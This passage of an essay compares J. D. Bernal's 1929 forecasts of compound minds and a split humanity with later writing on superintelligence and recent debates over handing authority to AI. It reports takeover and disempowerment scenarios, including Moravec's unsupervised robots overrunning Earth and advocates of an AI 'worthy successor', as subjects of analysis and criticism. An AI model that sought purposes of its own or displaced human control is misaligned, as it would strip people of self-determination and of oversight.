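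The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a scaling factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which puts the whole brain at 10 trillion instructions a second. He also found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, or by half every two years. A typical desk computer of 1989 was a million times too weak to match the brain, so at that rate desk computers would need forty years, until about 2029. A supercomputer was 10,000 times too weak. Moravec estimated that closing this gap would take "a little over twenty years", though his rate gives nearly 27.

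Replacing 10,000 with 1,000 or 100,000 moves each date by less than seven years. A mistake about what neurons do could move the dates much more. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which might leave computers short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate, closing that gap would take about 67 years.

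Chalmers thinks extrapolating from hardware is a poor guide because finding the right algorithms is the harder problem. The history of supercomputers supports his view. Japan's Earth Simulator, which was much more expensive than a Cray 2, passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2002, when nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

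### How sudden a break

Vinge combined Good's loop with the idea of a break in history. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence existed, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and that the change might take months, days or even hours. He thought von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind. In Vinge's view, faster technology without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of riches that people would never properly absorb. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the singularity as a discontinuity after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. By that definition, Bernal's essay doesn't describe a singularity, because it contains no artificial agents.

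The change Bernal imagined was at least as large as Vinge's. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on earth, while Bernal compared the replacement of our original living substance to the first appearance of life, though he thought it might be "as gradual and imperceptible". Bernal too reached a point beyond which he could not see, and said of humanity's last stage that "from here it is out of sight". Vinge put that point within a few decades, whereas Bernal reached it only after minds had spread across space and lived for ages.

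Vinge does not list Bernal among his sources. He does cite Stapledon's *Star Maker*, but as an example of how writers could once set such fantasies millions of years ahead, and the debt Stapledon acknowledged to Bernal concerned artificial planets, not minds.

### The compound mind

Bernal came much closer to superintelligence when he wrote about joined brains. If surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, he reasoned, they can also connect it to a cell in someone else's brain, and the signal can travel by radio as well as by wire. People would first use the connection to exchange thoughts more efficiently when they worked together. It would gradually become permanent, until two or more brains worked as a single organism, which Bernal called a compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality, because its internal connections would be denser than its connections to the others.

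A compound mind could outlive its members. Before an old brain died, it would pass almost all its memories and feelings to the common stock, and a new brain would take its place. Bernal recognized that this might look like "a way of cheating death", since the old brain does die. He replied that each member would feel itself part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical religious believer does. Feelings would pass directly from one person to another. Some members would look after the others and some would specialize in the senses, and Bernal expected a hierarchy to develop.

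Bernal thought these minds would also experience time differently. A tennis player already treats the ball's position a moment from now as part of the present. He suggested that with enough scientific knowledge, the present might extend to years or centuries of past and future.

Bernal's scheme depends on getting from joined brain cells to shared thoughts, a step he hardly discusses. Connecting cells in two brains does not enable either brain to interpret the other's signals. Vinge, who hoped for direct links between brains and computers, warned that simply putting a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested experiments on animals in which the link was in place while the embryo's brain was forming. Bostrom raises a related difficulty in *Superintelligence* (2014): each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so one brain cannot simply read what another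 has stored. Bernal's adults would have to learn to interpret one another's signals, and they might not be able to.

Bernal was also inconsistent about whether the members would keep their identity. In the chapter on the Flesh he says they would, but two chapters later he says that the links would impair "the very existence of the ego", and that each member would have to find some balance with the group.

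He left open whether compound minds would merge into one intelligence or develop separately and come into conflict. He thought "spatial considerations" favoured many minds, presumably because signals take time to travel; a radio message takes nearly seventeen minutes to cross the earth's orbit. But he allowed that better communication and more rational behaviour might favour a single mind. In his 2014 book, Bostrom asks a similar question about AI, whether a single power will end up in control or several will compete.

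### Which kind of superintelligence

In the same book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Vinge had earlier distinguished in a similar way between "weak" superhumanity, which only thinks faster, and "strong" superhumanity. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

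Bernal's compound mind fits Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence best. Bostrom notes that a group of minds might become so closely integrated that it turned into a single mind, which is the transition Bernal described. Bernal's claim that such minds would understand far more than any individual is less well supported. He explains why they would perceive more, remember more and live longer, but not why they would grasp things that no human being could. He also imagined a "relatively small set of mental units", whereas Bostrom's collective form gets its power largely from having many minds. The case for calling the compound mind superintelligent therefore depends on how much a few brains would gain from sharing everything.

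Vinge's strong superhumanity is the closest later match to Bernal's joined minds. Vinge expected its minds to exchange information at widely varying rates, sometimes far faster than speech, and to merge parts of themselves or change size to suit a problem. He suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might mark the difference between oneself and others. Bernal had used much the same test 64 years earlier when he said that denser connections inside each brain would preserve its individuality.

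Moravec also imagined minds that share memories, but by copying them. An uploaded person could take selected memories or skills from someone else, with each memory marked to show whose body it came from. Since nobody could carry all of civilization's knowledge, people would keep exchanging what they had for something better, and would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. These combinations would be temporary, some of them very brief. Bernal's members, by contrast, join a lasting group through a live connection and stay until they die, so his compound mind is more like an immortal institution than Moravec's constantly changing mixture is.

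### Machines without aims of their own

Good saw that ultraintelligent machines would raise a problem of control. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", and in 1965 he wrote that the first one would be the last invention we ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected robots to make more and more decisions for themselves and so develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

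Nothing of this kind happens to the machines in Bernal's essay, which are sense organs and limbs that minds operate from a distance. Bernal calls them "angels" because they could enter the earth's interior or the stars, where no living body could survive, but elsewhere he describes the distant sense organs as "inert". He also wanted artificial life to be "ancillary to human activity". He did not want it to evolve freely except in experiments, but his reason was that evolution takes too long, not that it might produce a rival. Even the living material that replaces parts of the brain never becomes a separate mind.

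The beings in Bernal's essay who have both superior powers and aims of their own are altered humans, so he had no reason to ask how people could control an artificial intelligence. He still wrote that the dangers to humanity and its successors would not decrease as they became wiser, because "knowing more and wanting more they will dare more".

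## What becomes of the people who are not altered

In his last chapter, Bernal imagines that perhaps a tenth of humanity changes and gains power over the rest. He had introduced the idea of such a division at the end of the chapter on the Devil, where "humanizers" and "mechanizers" struggle over the future. One side might defeat the other, but humanity might also split into a section that lived a balanced human life and a section "groping unsteadily beyond it". Bernal called this dimorphism, the biological term for the occurrence of two distinct forms within a species.

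### How the split would happen

Bernal began with an analogy from evolution, in which more fish stayed in the sea than ever moved onto land. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because humanity had for the first time become virtually one society, and he knew of no case in which a new type had developed in the middle of a single society. But he thought a society could produce another within itself, which would grow steadily more distinct.

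Past aristocracies had never permanently separated from everyone else. They differed only superficially and did not keep advancing, so either they fell or their advantages spread. Bernal thought scientists might be an exception. At first, scientific bodies would only advise governments. As psychology improved, advice would become more powerful and force less so, until the advisers held the real power without formally taking it. They would keep the world running as a "food and comfort machine", pursue their research, and use psychology and physiology to direct the masses into harmless occupations, in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

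The scientists, together with technicians, experts and others who thought like them, would then begin to alter their bodies and settle in space. Bernal put this group at about ten per cent of the world's population, or about 200 million people in 1929. He expected the majority to leave such "fanatical but useful people" alone. If the majority ever realized that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. Even a revolt that swept science from the earth would fail, because science would already be on its way to the stars.

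The majority's tolerance of the change is hardly consent. Nobody asks them about it, and they tolerate it partly because they are prosperous and partly because the people making it have conditioned them. Bernal does not separate the two causes.

Bostrom summarizes Bertrand Russell's *Icarus* (1924) as arguing that without more kindliness in the world, technology would mainly increase people's power to harm one another. According to Bernal, the prospect of existing rulers conditioning the masses appalled Russell. Bernal replied that such a state was possible but unstable. Its rulers would become less efficient, and the intelligent people they excluded would resist more and more effectively until there was a revolution. Only scientists could make the system last, and even they would have to keep increasing their power over nature or decline into an ordinary aristocracy.

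Bernal answered a moral objection with a prediction that rulers who condition the masses would eventually fall. If conditioning the masses is wrong, it is worse when the people doing it can never lose power. The prediction is doubtful, since rulers who could make the masses perfectly docile might do the same to their most intelligent opponents, or win them over with a share of power. Three years later, in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley imagined a stable society of the kind that should eventually fall on Bernal's theory. In Bostrom's summary, ten world controllers keep a caste society placid with conditioning and a drug, and hold back science in case it upsets the balance.

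### Two obstacles and a Soviet state

Bernal saw two obstacles to the split. One was that scientists needed everyone else, so they could not become a closed caste. Laboratories were coming to resemble factories, with more and more routine workers, and research required ever more first-class minds. Until somebody could recognize a future genius in an infant or an ovum, or make one out of any infant, scientists would have to educate the whole population to find those minds.

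The other obstacle was scientists' loyalty to humanity. Bernal thought that scientists were much like other people outside their work, and that nobody would be more shocked than they would to hear that they were creating a new species and abandoning most of mankind. They felt they were serving humanity whether they invented submarines or the depth charges that destroy them.

Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken with time. Scientists would gain control of large funds, and their institutions might become almost independent states, running experiments that outsiders were less and less able to judge. The results might force scientists into positions they would never have chosen, because "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity".

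This account of how loyalty might fade is plausible, but Bernal says much less about why scientists would stop needing recruits from outside. Wider education, which he also predicted, would bring in more people from ordinary families. He remarks that the whole question would become one of numbers once the authorities controlled the "quantity and quality of population". He may have meant that scientists would eventually produce their own recruits.

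Bernal doubted that a capitalist state would allow a scientific institution to become so rich and powerful. He therefore thought it very probable that the world would first pass to "complete proletarian dictatorship". He imagined a future Soviet state, safe from capitalist attack, in which the scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Schools would teach people to place scientific values above moral and political ones, so there would be little effective opposition to the scientists. The scientists would come to identify with science more than with any class, nation or "humanity outside science".

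This is an odd outcome for a Marxist to imagine, since the workers win power and then lose it to experts. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* says that Bernal was extraordinarily affected by a Soviet delegation that came to a London congress in 1931 and presented science as a way of solving social and economic problems. He soon visited the Soviet Union. As a member of the Communist Party, he later argued that only socialist planning could use science effectively for the good of society, whereas the ruling scientists in his essay end up serving science.

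Soviet history did not follow his forecast, as politicians remained in control of the scientists. Tribune notes that Soviet scientists gained money and prestige but worked under much more direct government supervision. Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, whose theories of genetics were false, led to the persecution of scientists who objected.

### Extinction or a zoo

Bernal described the completed split from two points of view. From one, the scientists become a new species and leave humanity behind. From the other, "the humanity that counts" changes all together and leaves behind only those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". If earth did not have room for both kinds, he wrote, the better organized beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defence" until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Bernal does not say whether he meant killing people or preventing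 births, and inconvenience is a very low threshold for doing either in self-defence.

Bernal also proposed a gentler solution, in which the altered would live in space and the old mankind would keep the earth. Early in the essay, he had suggested letting the earth return to a more natural state for people who cared about primitive nature. In the later passage, the altered regard the people living there with "a curious reverence" and may turn the world into "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants do not know they are there for observation and experiment. Bernal adds that this should please both the scientists, who want knowledge, and the humanists, who want a good life on earth. It is hard to tell how far he was joking.

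Bernal presented all this as a forecast, though he thought a fully objective one was impossible, and his own sympathies show. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and risky experiment "the essential quality of life". The harshest phrases about unaltered people less clearly express his own view, because they are part of a point of view he was describing.

Bernal admitted that he too felt distaste for the bodily changes, which counts against reading the essay as simple advocacy. So does his treatment of Aldous Huxley, D. H. Lawrence and Russell, whose recent books had expressed doubts about science or mechanization. He wrote that they might be true prophets or might only be mourning a lost past. Meanwhile, he said, each person must follow his own desires, "accepting that his opponent may be as right as himself". This generous view fits badly with the last chapter, in which one side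 conditions the other.

Bernal also ended in doubt. He wrote that the zoo "somehow" fails as a solution because it is probable, and people do not really want the probable. Even the least religious, he thought, hope for some superhuman event that will perfect the universe or destroy it. In his final sentence he asked whether people will turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires, or whether knowing their own power will change those desires. The essay is more a forecast than a warning, because Bernal could see that the outcome was frightening but proposed nothing to prevent it. He leaned towards the mechanizers but was uneasy about where they were going.

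### Moravec's and Kurzweil's successors

In *Mind Children*, Moravec foresaw a harsher outcome than Bernal did, a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he was much more cheerful about it. Unlike Bernal's successors, who begin as people, most of Moravec's begin as robots.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview by Charles Platt, Moravec described a future in which, by about 2040, robots do every job better than people and a tax on automated companies supports everyone from birth. Some companies move their research into space, where materials are plentiful and there are no regulations. One of them goes out of business and leaves its robots unsupervised. They compete, evolve and spread, and eventually seek the earth's materials too. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".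 He considered this future at least 50 per cent probable, much like Bernal's even chance.

Moravec also had an equivalent of Bernal's human zoo. His machines would be interested in humanity as their own past and could re-create all of human civilization in a simulation. He regarded them as a continuation of humanity, no more a cause of extinction than a new generation of children is. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) observed that in Moravec's world the individual would become deathless while the species vanished. Bernal's zoo would instead preserve the old species, whose members would still die.

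When Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec answered that they would "get used to it". He added that nobody would force it on them, and that they could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to buy one that learns, and so on. But people who buy a cleaning robot have not agreed to a takeover, and those who refuse to buy one face it too. Moravec conceded elsewhere in the interview that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is.

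Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, and his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. If everyone merged, no unaltered people would be left to displace or keep in a zoo. If some people refused to merge or could not afford to, Bernal's problem would return, with merged people in place of his altered tenth.

### Choice and violence

Organized transhumanists have made individual choice central to their programme. In the 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom reprints, they favour wide personal choice about enhancement, respect for autonomy, and solidarity with the interests and dignity of all people. They also advocate the well-being of all sentience, including animals, modified life forms and any future artificial intellects. Bernal's zoo might meet the well-being standard, since its inhabitants are prosperous and content,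 but it clearly fails on autonomy because they do not know what is being done with them.

Unlike Bernal, Julian Huxley wanted the whole species to change. When he proposed the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 book that Bostrom quotes, he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and not just an individual here and there. James Hughes later argued for making enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone. That would help people who could not otherwise afford them, but some would still refuse. Bernal thought any attempt to change the whole population would cause a struggle, and he saw avoiding one as an advantage of the split.

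The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi expected the split itself to cause the struggle. In a 2002 passage that Bostrom quotes, they warned that "posthumans" would probably see normal humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that normal humans might strike first. They proposed making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity. Bernal's remark about self-defence is an example of the attitude they feared, from a writer with some sympathy for the altered side. But their law would not have banned the surgery Bernal imagined, because its effects are not inherited.

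Bostrom reports that transhumanists agree that murder or enslavement by either side would be an atrocity, but deny that genetic changes that improve health, memory or lifespan are likely to lead to either. This is a reasonable answer for changes of that size, since people already differ a good deal in all three. It is much weaker for Bernal's scheme, in which the two groups no longer share a way of life, a kind of body or, eventually, a planet. Bostrom also allows that it could be a crime against humanity to create something able to destroy humanity, such as a superintelligent machine, without thorough risk analysis and safety features.

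### Handing the future to AI

The same question of consent has come up in recent disputes about AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 for people interested in creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Its organizer, Dan Faggella, suggested that AI might carry consciousness further than humans can. A biologist there hoped to merge people with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition, which is very close to Bernal's dimorphism. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing. Bernal likewise imagined a new life that kept the spirit of the old and none of its substance. Vox adds that most people would probably find the group's views repugnant.

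Such an outcome could happen even if people did not favour it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. If AI replaces people in one area after another, people lose that protection. They might notice and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Bernal's first obstacle to dimorphism was a similar dependence, that of his scientists on other people. Kulveit and colleagues give a better reason than he did to expect this dependence to weaken, because machines could do the work for which the scientists needed others.

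Some people in the AI industry regard the outcome as settled. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want humanity to live under the rule of an AI but saw no other option. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says that people across the industry share the view that AI will sideline humans because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Bernal's opening sentence separated "the future of desire" from "the future of fate", but a forecast of this kind can help bring about the outcome if the people able to prevent it believe the forecast and stop trying.

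The argument became public in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. Mills also recalled Elon Musk's view that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Bernal's zoo differs from this in that its inhabitants would not know they were being kept.

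Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial and points out that the general public strongly opposes a handover. Amodei's stated principle still conflicts directly with Bernal's scheme, in which a contented majority leaves the running of the world in "more efficient hands". None of them cites Bernal in these remarks.

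Castro reports that Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is clear for a single task but harder to apply to a long series of them, as Bernal's scientists show. They only give advice, but they end up ruling because everyone comes to depend on it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Bernal considered no such limit on the altered and expected the gap between them and everyone else to keep growing.
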